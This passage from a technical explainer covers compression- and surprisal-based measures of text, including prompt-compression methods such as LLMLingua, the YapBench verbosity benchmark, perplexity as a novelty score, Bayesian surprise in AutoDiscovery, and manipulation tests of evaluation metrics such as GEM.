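Compression can also show how a collection of generated texts differs from real ones. Franca and Tong's *Jeffreys coding divergence* measures omissions and unrealistic text separately.

They fit one compressor to 512 real texts and another to 512 generated texts, then freeze both. Each compressor assigns a probability to any text, written $q_P$ for the one fitted to real text and $q_G$ for the other. On held-out texts, they compute how many extra bits per byte the wrong compressor needs:

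$$\hat{D}_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\sum_{x \in \text{real}} \log_2 \frac{q_P(x)}{q_G(x)}}{\text{bytes of real text}}, \qquad \hat{D}_{\text{fid}} = \frac{\sum_{x \in \text{generated}} \log_2 \frac{q_G(x)}{q_P(x)}}{\text{bytes of generated text}}.$$

The divergence is the average of two terms, *coverage* and *fidelity*. Coverage is high if real text contains patterns that the generator seldom produces, and fidelity is high if the generator produces patterns that are rare in real text. Both compressors use more bits on text that is hard to compress, so most of that difficulty cancels out. Franca and Tong freeze the compressors during the test because otherwise each would adapt to the other's text and the gap would shrink.

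The compressors use context-tree weighting, which needs no tokenizer and predicts each bit from up to 20 preceding bits. It averages the predictions from contexts of different lengths, giving more weight to the lengths that worked best on the texts used for fitting.

The diffusion model Plaid had a coverage of 0.085 bits per byte and a fidelity of 0.075. ELF-M had a better fidelity, 0.050, but a worse coverage, 0.181. Its texts looked realistic but lacked some of the variety of real text. The Periodic sampler, which cycles through common tokens, had a coverage of 5.94, while no trained model exceeded 0.48.

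Twenty bits is two and a half characters of English, so the measure tests spelling and short letter patterns but cannot detect an incoherent argument. The Mirror sampler, which draws common tokens at random and then repeats them, had an overall divergence of 0.479. CoBit-M, a trained model, was only slightly better at 0.456.

### Shortening prompts with Selective Context

Providers of large models charge by the token, and long prompts take longer to process. A small model can mark the predictable parts of a prompt for deletion before the large one processes it. If the original prompt has $L$ tokens and the shortened version has $\tilde{L}$, the compression rate is $\tau = \tilde{L}/L$ and the compression ratio is $1/\tau$. A prompt cut to a quarter of its length has a ratio of 4, written 4x.

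*Selective Context*, which Li, Dong and colleagues (2023) present in *Compressing Context to Enhance Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models*, works in three steps:

1. A small model computes the surprisal of every token. It reads one sentence at a time, because surprisal tends to fall towards the end of a long text and the method would delete too much there.
2. The software groups tokens into noun phrases and adds up the surprisal in each phrase. Phrases worked better than single tokens or whole sentences.
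3. It deletes the phrases whose surprisal falls below a chosen percentile.

Li and colleagues tested this on news articles, scientific papers and chat logs written after the large models were trained. They compared the large models' answers when given the shortened text with their answers when given the full text. The table gives ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap, and BERTScore, which compares the BERT model's representations of the words.

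| Share deleted | ROUGE-1, random deletion | ROUGE-1, Selective Context | BERTScore, random deletion | BERTScore, Selective Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.666 | 0.714 | 0.899 | 0.931 |
| 50% | 0.576 | 0.642 | 0.873 | 0.900 |
| 80% | 0.450 | 0.464 | 0.847 | 0.866 |

Using surprisal to choose what to cut clearly works better than cutting at random when half the text is removed, but at 80% its advantage in word overlap almost disappears. The table also gives reason to be cautious about BERTScore, which stays near 0.85 even when 80% of the text is deleted at random. In a separate question-answering test, GPT-3.5 replied that it did not know in 4 of 200 cases with half the text deleted, and in 27 of 200 with 80% deleted.

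### LLMLingua

Selective Context treats all parts of a prompt alike and ignores how one deletion affects the next. *LLMLingua* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) addresses both problems, assuming a prompt with an instruction, several worked examples and a question.

1. *Set the budget.* The instruction keeps 85% of its tokens and the question 90%, because the answer depends on them directly. The examples get what is left. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens of instruction, 100 of question and 1,800 of examples, and the target is 400 tokens. The instruction and question take 85 and 90, which leaves 225 for the examples, or 12.5% of their length.
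2. *Drop whole examples.* The small model ranks the examples by perplexity and keeps those with the highest, up to twice the budget, here 450 tokens.
3. *Drop tokens.* The software splits the remaining prompt into segments of 100 tokens. It computes each token's probability after the already shortened earlier segments and deletes the most predictable tokens.

Jiang and colleagues first fine-tuned the small model on text from a large model, so that its predictions would be closer to those of the model that will process the text. Their small models were versions of GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama.

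On prompts for summarising scientific papers, LLMLingua had a ROUGE-1 score of 54.2 out of 100 at 4x compression, and Selective Context had 51.3. LLMLingua's score fell to 44.4 at 9x, and Selective Context's fell to 42.5 at 8x. Jiang and colleagues report compression of up to 20x with little loss across their four datasets, but LLMLingua's summarisation score had already dropped considerably between 4x and 9x. Ranking examples by high perplexity also has an obvious weakness, because a garbled example would rank first.

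### LongLLMLingua

Neither method uses the question to decide what to delete from the rest of the prompt. This is a serious fault when a prompt contains twenty documents and only one has the answer, because an irrelevant document full of unusual names has high surprisal and is kept. In *LongLLMLingua* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), both methods performed poorly on such tasks. On questions from the NaturalQuestions dataset, the large model did worse with the text they kept than with no documents at all.

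LongLLMLingua adds the question at each stage:

1. For each document, the small model computes the surprisal of the *question* after reading the document, and keeps the documents that lower it most. It also scores a fixed sentence after the question, which states that the documents contain the answer. Scoring the documents given the question worked less well, because most of a long document is irrelevant to the question either way.
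2. For each token in the remaining documents, it compares predictability with and without the question:

$$s_i = \mathrm{perplexity}(x_i \mid x_{<i}) - \mathrm{perplexity}(x_i \mid x^{\text{que}}, x_{<i}).$$

3. It deletes fewer tokens from the more relevant documents and moves those documents to the front, because large models often overlook material in the middle of a long prompt.
4. After the large model answers, the software repairs damaged names. In one example the prompt had shortened "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" to "Wilhelmgen", the model copied that, and the software restored the full name.

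Jiang and colleagues show that the score in step 2 is equivalent to PMI between the token and the question, given the preceding text. High-scoring tokens clustered around the document with the answer, while ordinary perplexity showed no pattern.

On NaturalQuestions, LongLLMLingua's compressed prompts improved GPT-3.5's performance by up to 21.4% over the original prompts, at about a quarter of the length. The largest gain came when the relevant document was tenth in the original prompt. For prompts of about 10,000 tokens, compression of 2x to 6x made the whole process, including the small model's work, 1.4 to 2.6 times as fast. Much of the benefit comes from choosing the right documents, since the document ranking alone was also much more robust than the other methods.

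### When a task depends on predictable words

In the first section's example, the sentence about fog lowered the surprisal of "late" to 1 bit, the same as the full stop. A compressor that keeps the three most surprising tokens of the next sentence would turn "The ferry is late." into "The ferry is". The large model might guess the missing word, but the ferry could also be cancelled because of the fog. Adding the question does not help with this word, because a token's PMI with the question can never exceed its surprisal, which limits "late" to 1 bit.

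*The Perplexity Paradox* (2026) examines why code tolerates prompt compression better than mathematics does. It argues that perplexity generally reflects how predictable the text is, not how much the task needs it. Zhuoshi Pan and colleagues raised the same objection in 2024 when they introduced LLMLingua-2, and added that a left-to-right model scores each token using only the text before it.

LLMLingua-2 therefore uses a smaller model that reads in both directions, rather than surprisal, and trains it on GPT-4's choices of which tokens to keep (*Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down*, 2026). *Compression Method Matters* (2026) reports that LLMLingua-2 is 3 to 6 times as fast as LLMLingua. *Prompt Compression in the Wild* (2026) lists 355 million parameters for its standard version and 110 million for its small version, compared with 7 billion for the standard LLMLingua.

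Independent comparisons do not clearly favour one approach. *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025) tested six methods on 13 datasets, according to *Prompt Compression in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026). LLMLingua, LongLLMLingua and LLMLingua-2 all had an advantage under strong compression, so methods based on surprisal remained competitive. Shorter prompts did not noticeably shorten answers. The three large models' answers originally averaged 57 to 125 words, and compression with LLMLingua or LLMLingua-2 changed those averages by about 3 words at most.

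Some newer methods use no neural network. *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2026) compresses prompts of up to 2,000 characters with fixed rules, since running even a small model may not be worthwhile at that length.

### Redundancy is not the same as verbosity

A compressor can detect an answer that repeats itself, and a language model can also detect restatement and stock phrases, but neither can reliably detect padding made of varied facts. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the whole prompt is "42". A sensible reply would ask what the user wants. Gemini 3 Flash instead gave a list that included the atomic number of molybdenum, the angle of a rainbow, Jackie Robinson's shirt number and the code for an asterisk. These facts hardly help to predict one another, so the list would compress badly and look informative.

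Part of the difficulty is that varied padding contains information the user didn't ask for. A 2024 analysis by Zhengyu Hu and colleagues, cited by Borisov and colleagues, concluded that LLM judges favour long answers mainly because they contain more information, measured by conditional entropy.

Borisov and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring length against a known target. Their benchmark, YapBench, has 304 prompts for which a short answer is enough: 60 meaningless or ambiguous messages, 126 factual questions and 118 requests for a single line of code. For each prompt they wrote a *minimal sufficient answer*, the shortest one that is still correct and clear. If that answer has $B_i$ characters and a model's answer has $L_i$, the model's score is

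$$\mathrm{YapScore}_i = \max\{0,\, L_i - B_i\}.$$

The minimal answer to a question asking for the freezing point of water in Celsius is "0". A reply that adds the Fahrenheit figure and a note on pressure and impurities has 147 characters, so it scores 146, the number of characters beyond the minimal answer's length. A model's overall index is the average of its median scores in the three categories.

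Among 76 models available at the end of 2025, the index ranged from 23 characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest, to 1,427 for GLM-4.5. Newer models tended to be slightly wordier, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21. Results also differed by category within a model. GPT-5 typically added 8.5 characters to a factual answer and 272.5 to a reply to an ambiguous message.

YapBench does not check whether an answer is right, so "Saturn" would get a perfect score as the answer to "What is the largest planet?" It also counts a useful warning the same as filler. Someone also has to write the minimal answer, which is easy for a question about a capital city but much harder for a proof or a peer review, where people may disagree about what is sufficient.

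## Scoring surprise and novelty

Some researchers use high surprisal as a score for novelty, because a new scientific idea, an original story or a good joke should be hard to predict, while padding and boilerplate are easy. Random tokens would score higher still, so a sensible rule is to rank texts by surprisal only if they are already known to be coherent and correct. Most of the evidence supports this rule, but surprisal can also rank coherent, correct texts badly.

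### New ideas in scientific papers

Wang (2024), in *A Content-Based Novelty Measure for Scholarly Publications*, trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on English Wikipedia and used the model's average surprisal on a paper to measure the paper's novelty. In one example, a passage on quantum physics proposes a method that works at a certain temperature. The word "low", the usual condition for such experiments, had a surprisal of 2.58 bits, while "room", which would be an advance, had 4.42 bits. This difference is less than 2 bits, and a single rare surname could add more than that.

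Wang then scored 80 papers from a yearly competition in authorship verification, the task of deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. Three experts agreed that 25 of the papers were novel, and these had higher surprisal on average than the other 55. This was about as favourable a test as surprisal could have, because the papers all described work on one task in a similar format. Even so, eight papers that the experts did not consider novel had an average surprisal above 5 bits per token. Two of them were full of formulas, and one used odd syntax and addressed the reader as "you". Three others described a series of small improvements by a single team, whose writing style seems to have raised the scores.

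In *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, Zhang and Evans (2025) computed the perplexity of more than two million abstracts with five open models of up to 8 billion parameters. Rank correlations between the models were at least 0.93, so a small scorer was enough. As a first check, 11 scientists named 33 papers they found surprising and 20 they found unsurprising. Zhang and Evans also looked up papers on lists of the scientific highlights of 2024.

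| Papers | Average perplexity, OLMo 1B | Average perplexity, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Named as surprising | 21.80 | 13.20 |
| *Nature*'s 10 | 18.86 | 12.25 |
| *Physics World* breakthroughs | 18.78 | 11.02 |
| Retracted papers | 15.61 | 11.99 |
| All research articles | 13.62 | 9.15 |
| Named as unsurprising | 13.12 | 9.63 |
| Review articles | 12.27 | 8.97 |

The surprising papers have perplexity well above average, while the unsurprising ones are close to average. Retracted papers also score well above average, and under Llama 3 they score higher than the physics breakthroughs. Ranking papers by perplexity alone would mix discoveries with withdrawn results near the top, so the rule's requirement of correctness matters.

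Zhang and Evans also compared the perplexity of 8,005 conference papers with their reviews. Reviewers of high-perplexity papers used words such as "perhaps" and "might" more often. They also tended to disagree more in their ratings, though this difference was statistically significant with only two of the four scorers. Average ratings rose with perplexity, but the correlation was as low as 0.03, at which perplexity explains about 0.1% of the variation in ratings. The 127 papers that won awards at major AI conferences had higher perplexity than the others.

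In the natural and social sciences, high-perplexity papers were more common in both the most prestigious 5% of journals and the least prestigious 5%. Each additional unit of log-perplexity multiplied a paper's odds of appearing in the top group by at least 1.72 and in the bottom group by at least 1.65. Zhang and Evans suggest that surprising work either gets into an elite journal or ends up in a minor one. A simpler explanation is that original papers and badly written ones both have high perplexity. In the top journals, high-perplexity papers received fewer citations in the short term, and it is too early to tell whether they will catch up.

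In the arts and humanities, perplexity correlated negatively with a journal's citation rate (−0.23 or lower), while the correlation in the sciences was positive and much weaker (about 0.04). Papers funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, tended to have high perplexity, and those funded by the National Institutes of Health tended to have low perplexity. Part of that difference may come from the subjects the agencies fund, since medical abstracts follow a fixed format.

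To test whether perplexity reflects ideas or wording, Zhang and Evans replaced up to ten words in each of 1,000 abstracts with synonyms. Perplexity changed by less than half a standard deviation, which they consider marginal. But the correlation between perplexity and ratings is 0.03, so a change of that size could easily hide the difference between a well-rated paper and a poorly rated one. Perplexity may help an editor pick out a group of papers worth a second look, but it is of little use for judging any single paper.

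### Why the scorer has to be older than the papers

A scorer trained on today's web can underestimate how new an idea was when it was first published. Many doctors did not believe the researchers who first blamed stomach ulcers on a bacterium, but the scorer would give that claim low surprisal because thousands of web pages now repeat it. The error is worst for the most important papers, because other people write about those most.

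Zhang and Evans therefore scored only papers published after each model's training data ended, which for Llama 3 8B meant papers from April 2023 onwards. This cutoff is an imperfect safeguard because many papers appear online as preprints months before journal publication. Wang's scorer probably does not meet the cutoff requirement, as its Wikipedia text ran to March 2022 and the experts judged the papers with knowledge up to mid-2022.

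A scorer can also be too old. GPT-2, for example, would give a routine paper on COVID-19 a higher surprise score than an equally routine one on influenza. Comparisons work best between papers from the same few months, soon after the scorer's training cutoff.

### Creative writing

Developers often train models on pairs of responses, making the response that people preferred more likely. One common method is *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO. Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, changed it so that some pairs count for more than others. If $\ell_{\text{DPO}}$ is the ordinary loss for a pair, the new loss is

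$$\ell = (\lambda_d\,\delta + \lambda_n\,\nu + \lambda_s\,\xi + \lambda_q\,\gamma)\;\ell_{\text{DPO}},$$

where $\delta$, $\nu$, $\xi$ and $\gamma$ are the diversity, novelty, surprise and quality of the preferred response, and each $\lambda$ sets the weight of one of them. Surprise is the response's perplexity given the prompt, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The scorer was Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, which is larger than the two models they trained, so the study does not show that a small scorer would do.

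The pairs came from tests of human creativity, and the preferred response was always the one people had rated as more creative. Surprise could therefore only change how much weight a preferred response got. This built the rule about coherent texts into the training method, because random tokens would never have been preferred and so would have gained nothing.

The trained models scored higher on surprise, but they had been trained using the same measure. A better test is 320 blind comparisons in which people chose the more creative of two texts. The model trained for novelty, diversity and surprise beat all four baselines, including GPT-4o. Adding the separate quality score made it slightly less successful. The comparisons used only four prompts from one task, and they do not show how much surprise contributed to the winning model's lead. Ismayilzada and colleagues also noticed that their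 models gave more unsafe or toxic responses, even to prompts that did not ask for them.

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, use a frozen model for both surprise and quality. For a request $z$ and an output $x$, their score is

$$\mathrm{CoVO}(z, x) = \underbrace{\lambda_v \log p(z \mid x)}_{\text{value}} \; \underbrace{-\,\lambda_o \log p(x \mid z)}_{\text{originality}}.$$

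The value term is high if the scorer can predict the request from the output. For example, a sonnet about a ferry should make the request "Write a sonnet about a ferry" easy to predict. The originality term is the surprisal of the output given the request.

With the equal weights that Franceschelli and Musolesi used in their experiments, Bayes' rule reduces this to $\log p(z) - \log p(x)$. Because $\log p(z)$ is the same for every output, the score would reward outputs that are improbable on their own, whether or not they answer the request. In practice, they divide each term by its number of tokens, so the score still depends on the request. They also compare each token with the most likely one at its position.

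Dividing by length does not make the two terms equally strong. Suppose a good poem has a surprisal of 3 bits per token, and the request has 2 bits per token once the model has read the poem. The score is 3 − 2 = 1. Random tokens might have 15.6 bits and leave the request at 5, for a score of 10.6. Value can fall only to about the level it would have if the model predicted the request without help, but originality can keep rising. Franceschelli and Musolesi used the score to train models that were already fluent, in one version with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They report better and more original outputs in tasks including poetry and mathematics. The score would need a separate check for coherence to rank texts of unknown quality.

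### Jokes

According to one old theory of humour, people laugh when a punchline breaks the expectation that the set-up created. Xie, Li and Pu (2020) tested this in *Uncertainty and Surprisal Jointly Deliver the Punchline*, using GPT-2 on 1,526 two-sentence jokes and as many ordinary sentence pairs. They computed the second sentence's average surprisal given the first, and its *uncertainty*, which is the entropy of the model's predictions averaged across the sentence's positions.

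Jokes scored slightly higher on both surprisal and uncertainty. A classifier that used surprisal alone was right 55.7% of the time, where guessing gives about 50%. Uncertainty alone reached 57.4%, and the two together reached 58.3%. A classifier that used only word meanings reached 82.3%, and adding both measures raised it to 83.7%. Surprisal was not a good guide here, even though the sentences were all coherent and so met the rule's conditions.

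One reason may be that the surprise in a joke has to make sense afterwards. *Pun Generation with Surprise* (2019) describes a good pun word as surprising in its immediate context but associated with the text as a whole. In "The harbour master's article passed pier review", the word "pier" is unexpected before "review" but is related to "harbour". A random word in the same place would be at least as surprising without being funny, and average surprisal measures only the surprise, not the association with the rest of the text.

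### Staying as informative as the prompt

Instead of rewarding high surprisal, one can aim for a suitable level. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *F-Eval*, a set of tests for basic language ability, do this when a model continues a passage. They compare the surprisal per token of the continuation $X$ with that of the prompt $C$:

$$\mathrm{Info}(X, C) = \left|\, \frac{1}{|X|}\log P(X \mid C) - \frac{1}{|C|}\log P(C) \,\right|.$$

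The best score is zero. Suppose the prompt averages 4 bits per token. A continuation that averages 4.3 bits is about as informative as the prompt. One that averages 1 bit is probably repeating or summarising it, and one that averages 9 bits has probably changed the subject. (The paper describes repetition as a much smaller log-probability, but it is the surprisal that gets smaller.)

In one example, the prompt is part of an essay on listening to children. The model ends the essay immediately, then states twice that the author's purpose is to persuade adults to listen to children. Every sentence is fluent, so a fluency test would miss the problem, but the repeated sentence has very low surprisal.

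Scores from a frozen DeepSeek 7B had a correlation of 0.85 with human ratings, and those from two other small models had correlations of 0.85 and 0.81. Sun and colleagues chose prompts that left room for a continuation and checked that the real next passage was about as informative as the prompt. Expecting this match would not suit a prompt that leads up to a conclusion, where a good continuation is a summary. Because the score is an average, nonsense with the right level of surprisal would also pass.

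### When the reader expects news

The right level of surprise also depends on why someone is speaking. People seldom mention the price of a pair of socks unless it is unusual, so a listener who hears someone bring it up will expect an unusual price, even though most socks are cheap.

Liu, Oh and Demberg (2026), in *Unpredictable But Expected*, tested whether language models' surprisal reflects such expectations. In one set of sentences, Mary is either a boring or a surprising person, and she digs a hole with either a shovel or a fork. Earlier studies had measured how fast people read sentences like these. The human results tended towards three effects, though not all of them were statistically significant:

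- *Facilitation*: "fork" is easier to read if Mary is surprising than if she is boring.
- *Inhibition*: "shovel" is harder to read if Mary is surprising.
- *Reversal*: if Mary is surprising, "fork" is easier to read than "shovel".

Liu and colleagues computed surprisal with nine models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Calling Mary surprising lowered the surprisal of "fork", but in all four kinds of context they tried, every model still gave the odd word a higher surprisal on average than the ordinary one. Using the models' internal layers, which can fit human reading better, did not change this.

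An invented example shows why. Suppose there are 40 odd tools that Mary might use, all equally likely.

| | Mary is boring | Mary is surprising |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "shovel" | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Probability of all 40 odd tools together | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Surprisal of "shovel" | 0.3 bits | 1.7 bits |
| Surprisal of "fork" | 10.0 bits | 6.1 bits |

If Mary is surprising, an odd tool is twice as likely as a shovel. But that probability is divided among many odd tools, so each one is still less likely than the shovel. A model can therefore assign a high probability to something unusual happening but a low probability to each unusual possibility. Liu and colleagues found support for this explanation by having models complete the sentences. The completions were more varied and less typical when the context called for news. Reasoning models that gave their judgements in words showed all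 three effects, but only when the context contained an explicit cue such as "surprising".

Readers of a scientific abstract also expect a new result, so high surprisal there may mean only that the abstract reports one of many possible ones.

### Changes in belief

Bayesian surprise comes closer to what a reader learns. Let $\theta$ stand for the hypotheses the reader is considering, with $P(\theta)$ the reader's beliefs before reading the text $x$ and $P(\theta \mid x)$ the beliefs afterwards. By Bayes' rule, surprisal splits into two parts:

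$$\underbrace{-\log_2 p(x)}_{\text{surprisal}} = \underbrace{D\big(P(\theta \mid x)\,\|\,P(\theta)\big)}_{\text{Bayesian surprise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{P(\theta \mid x)}\big[-\log_2 p(x \mid \theta)\big]}_{\text{what remains}}.$$

In the earlier example of a ferry company that might be well or badly run, the news that the ferry is late has a surprisal of 18.68 bits. Only 0.28 bits is a change in belief about the company. The other 18.40 bits come from details, such as the choice of words, that would be hard to predict even if you knew how well the company was run. The surprisal of random tokens is entirely of this second kind.

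The second part is never negative, so surprisal is an upper limit on Bayesian surprise. A text that a reader can easily predict cannot change their beliefs much. A text with high surprisal might change them a lot or not at all, which is why the rule adds conditions to surprisal.

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, use Bayesian surprise to guide an AI system that looks for patterns in scientific datasets. The system proposes a hypothesis and asks a language model several times whether it is true. It then runs an analysis, shows the model the results and asks again. If the model answers "true" $k$ times out of $n$ before the analysis and $k'$ times after it, the two sets of beliefs are

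$$\mathrm{Beta}(1 + k,\; 1 + n - k) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Beta}(1 + k + k',\; 1 + 2n - k - k').$$

A beta distribution describes how likely each possible value of an unknown probability is, here the probability that the data support the hypothesis. Suppose the model outputs "true" 8 times out of 10 before the analysis and 0 times out of 10 after it. The average belief falls from 0.75 to 0.41, and the Bayesian surprise is about 4.6 bits. If the model instead outputs "true" 8 times out of 10 after the analysis as well, the surprise is about 0.1 bits. The system counts a finding as surprising only if the average belief crosses 0.5.

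People with postgraduate training in science and engineering found 67% of the resulting discoveries surprising. When the system instead searched for hypotheses that the model described as surprising, the figure was 11%. That comparison used the model's written answers, so it does not show how well token surprisal would have worked. The method also satisfies the correctness rule because the system tests each hypothesis on data before scoring it.

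### Compression progress

A frozen model can register Bayesian surprise because its answers depend on what is in the prompt. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *compression progress* requires a model that learns. Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed that data are interesting to a learner as long as the learner is still finding shorter ways to encode them. If $\theta_{\text{old}}$ and $\theta_{\text{new}}$ are the learner's weights before and after some training, the progress on a text $x$ is the number of bits saved:

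$$\mathrm{progress}(x) = s_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x) - s_{\theta_{\text{new}}}(x).$$

The table gives invented code lengths for three texts of 100 tokens.

| Text | Before training | After training | Progress | Progress with a frozen scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 1,560 bits | 1,560 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Familiar boilerplate | 20 bits | 20 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Tide table | 600 bits | 200 bits | 400 bits | 0 |

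The tide table is interesting because it follows a pattern the learner had not yet discovered. With a frozen scorer, $\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}}$, so the difference is zero for every text, whatever the prompt or averaging formula.

The closest substitute is the new text's pointwise mutual information (PMI) with other texts. It measures what a frozen scorer can use immediately, but not what a model could learn through training.

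AutoDiscovery measured a model's belief in each hypothesis without mentioning earlier findings. The model's beliefs therefore stayed the same throughout a long search, and the system could count nearly the same discovery many times. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) asked experts to examine hypotheses that the system had scored as surprising. The experts judged that earlier findings already pointed to the answer for 13 of 44 hypotheses in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

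The 2026 study updated the model's beliefs through the prompt, without changing its weights. Before asking about a new hypothesis, the system showed the model the 25 most similar earlier ones and their results. The average number of surprising findings per 200 hypotheses fell from 85.1 to 53.3. Using the corrected score as the reward did not by itself increase the number of discoveries. Discoveries rose, by 31% on average, only when the system also skipped hypotheses that earlier findings had largely settled and chose ones unlike those it had already tested.

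## Testing whether the score can be inflated

Researchers usually judge a score by how well it correlates with human ratings of ordinary texts, but that correlation can disappear once someone tries to raise the score. For example, generative perplexity ranked trained diffusion models in much the same order as an LLM judge did, yet a repeating loop of common tokens scored better than almost all of the models. A sound score should not rise after a *manipulation*, which is a test edit that adds no relevant content, such as rewriting a text in a smoother style or padding it with empty sentences.

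### The procedure

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, describe a general test, which extends the one that Xu's group had used for GEM in 2024:

1. Score a few hundred candidates against their references.
2. Make the same kind of edit to every candidate, usually with a language model, and score the results against the same references.
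3. Compute the standardised change, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores before the edit and $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$ are those after it:

$$d = \frac{\mu' - \mu}{\sqrt{(\sigma'^2 + \sigma^2)/2}}.$$

4. Compute a 95% confidence interval for $d$, and test whether the average change is statistically significant.
5. Repeat with other edits and other kinds of text.

Dividing the change in average score by the standard deviation lets us compare a judge's marks out of 10 with a score in nats. If editing raises the average GEM score from 25 to 27 nats and the standard deviation is 20 before and after, $d$ is 0.1. Assuming roughly normal scores, a randomly chosen edited text then scores higher than a randomly chosen original about 53% of the time. At $d = 1$, this rises to about 76%.

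A score passes a degradation test if it falls significantly, and it passes a manipulation test if it does not rise significantly. Manipulation tests are easier to pass. A very noisy score passes because no change reaches significance, and a score that gives every text the same number always passes. Manipulation results therefore mean little without degradation results for the same score.

The 2026 study used six manipulations. One rephrased the text, and another appended the same empty sentences to every candidate. The other four made the text's opinions more favourable, less favourable, more hedged or more extreme. The hedging edit changed "the method is effective" to "the method may have some merit", and the extreme edit described a reasonable approach as a groundbreaking contribution. These four edits changed what the text claimed but gave the reader no new evidence.

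### Why editing cannot add information

Suppose an editor turns a candidate $X$ into $X'$ using only $X$ and perhaps some random choices, without seeing the reference $Y$ or going back to the task. The data-processing inequality then guarantees that $I(X';Y) \le I(X;Y)$. The proof splits the information that $X$ and $X'$ together contain about $Y$ in two ways:

$$I(X;Y) + I(X';Y \mid X) \;=\; I(X,X';Y) \;=\; I(X';Y) + I(X;Y \mid X').$$

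The term $I(X';Y \mid X)$ is the information $X'$ adds about $Y$ once $X$ is known. It is zero because the editor had no other source of information about $Y$. The last term on the right is never negative, so $I(X;Y)$ is at least as large as $I(X';Y)$.

The guarantee applies to averages, so an edit can still raise the score of a single text. The harbour log from the earlier example is right on 31 days out of 32 and gives, on average, about 0.80 bits of information about whether the ferry is late. On a day when the log is wrong, reversing the entry raises its pointwise score from −4 bits to 0.95. But an editor who cannot tell which entries are wrong will mostly reverse correct ones. Reversing one entry in eight at random reduces the mutual information from about 0.80 bits to about 0.39.

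Adding the same filler to every text does not change the mutual information, because a reader can remove the filler. The guarantee does not cover a reviewer who rereads the paper and adds a new criticism, and a sound score should be able to rise in that case.

### How estimation error weakens the guarantee

The inequality concerns true mutual information, which a scorer only estimates. Suppose the average score $\bar{S}$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value for the original texts and for every edited version under consideration. Then

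$$\bar{S}(X') \;\le\; I(X';Y) + \varepsilon \;\le\; I(X;Y) + \varepsilon \;\le\; \bar{S}(X) + 2\varepsilon.$$

The middle step is the data-processing inequality, and the first and last steps each allow an error of up to $\varepsilon$. If the true value is 20 nats and $\varepsilon$ is 3, the originals might score 17 and edited copies with the same information 23, a gain of 6 nats. An edit that destroys more than $2\varepsilon$ of true information still lowers the average score. Xu and colleagues, who give this bound, warn that $\varepsilon$ may be large when the edited texts are unlike those the scorer handles well.

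With a score such as GEM, the difference between two log-probabilities of the reference, one can work out where a gain would come from. If $p$ stands for the true probabilities and $q$ for the scorer's, the average score is

$$\bar{S}(X) = I(X;Y) \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(p(Y \mid X)\,\|\,q(Y \mid X))\big]}_{\text{what the scorer misses}} \;+\; \underbrace{D(p(Y)\,\|\,q(Y))}_{\text{baseline error}}.$$

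The baseline error does not depend on the candidate, so it cancels when comparing scores before and after an edit. The edit cannot increase the first term. The score can therefore rise only if the scorer misses less in the edited text, and by at most the amount it missed in the original. That limit would be zero for a perfect scorer but may be large for a small one.

Suppose a review contains 40 nats of information about the reference, and an 8-billion-parameter scorer captures 25 of them. The review's main criticism is in the middle of a long paragraph, and the scorer fails to match it to the same criticism in the reference. Putting that criticism on its own line might raise the score to 30, although an ideal reader would learn nothing new. The edit has increased the usable information. Not every such gain is cheating, since a clearer review may also help human readers, but an arrangement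 that suits a small model may not help people at all.

### Rephrasing and empty filler

In 2024, Xu and colleagues ran manipulation tests on the same 300 conference papers as their degradation tests. GEM used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as its scorer, and GPT-4o was again the judge. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 each rephrased the reviews, and a third edit added the same meaningless sentences to each section. The table gives standardised changes with 95% confidence intervals. In the last column, GEM's rewriting step used the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 instead of GPT-4o.

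| Edit | GPT-4o judge | GEM, GPT-4o rewriting | GEM, Llama 3.2 rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o rephrases | +0.19 (0.15 to 0.22) | −0.06 (−0.09 to −0.03) | −0.13 (−0.18 to −0.08) |
| Llama 3.1 rephrases | +0.10 (0.06 to 0.15) | −0.11 (−0.14 to −0.07) | +0.12 (0.08 to 0.17) |
| Empty filler | +0.11 (0.07 to 0.14) | −0.06 (−0.10 to −0.03) | +0.14 (0.09 to 0.19) |

All three edits raised the judge's grades, but none raised GEM scores in the standard form of the metric. Xu and colleagues took the idea of adding filler from an experiment by Alexander Goldberg and colleagues, in which meaningless text improved human ratings of reviews.

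The last column shows that much of GEM's resistance came from the large model that did the rewriting. When a weaker model did the rewriting, two of the three edits raised GEM at least as much as they raised the judge's grades, even though the scorer was the same. Lu and colleagues had already warned that a scorer may respond to "shortcuts" such as writing style, as an image classifier may learn to recognise cows by the grass around them.

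The published figures don't reliably show how GEM behaves with no rewriting. The paper prints the same three numbers for that variant after the manipulations as after the degradations, which looks like a copying error.

BARTScore precision, the probability of the candidate given the reference, was much easier to raise. Under the same Llama 3.1 scorer, it rose by 0.22 standard deviations when GPT-4o rephrased the reviews and by 0.54 when Llama 3.1 did. The preference for text from related models, described in earlier sections, is large enough here to outweigh real differences in quality.

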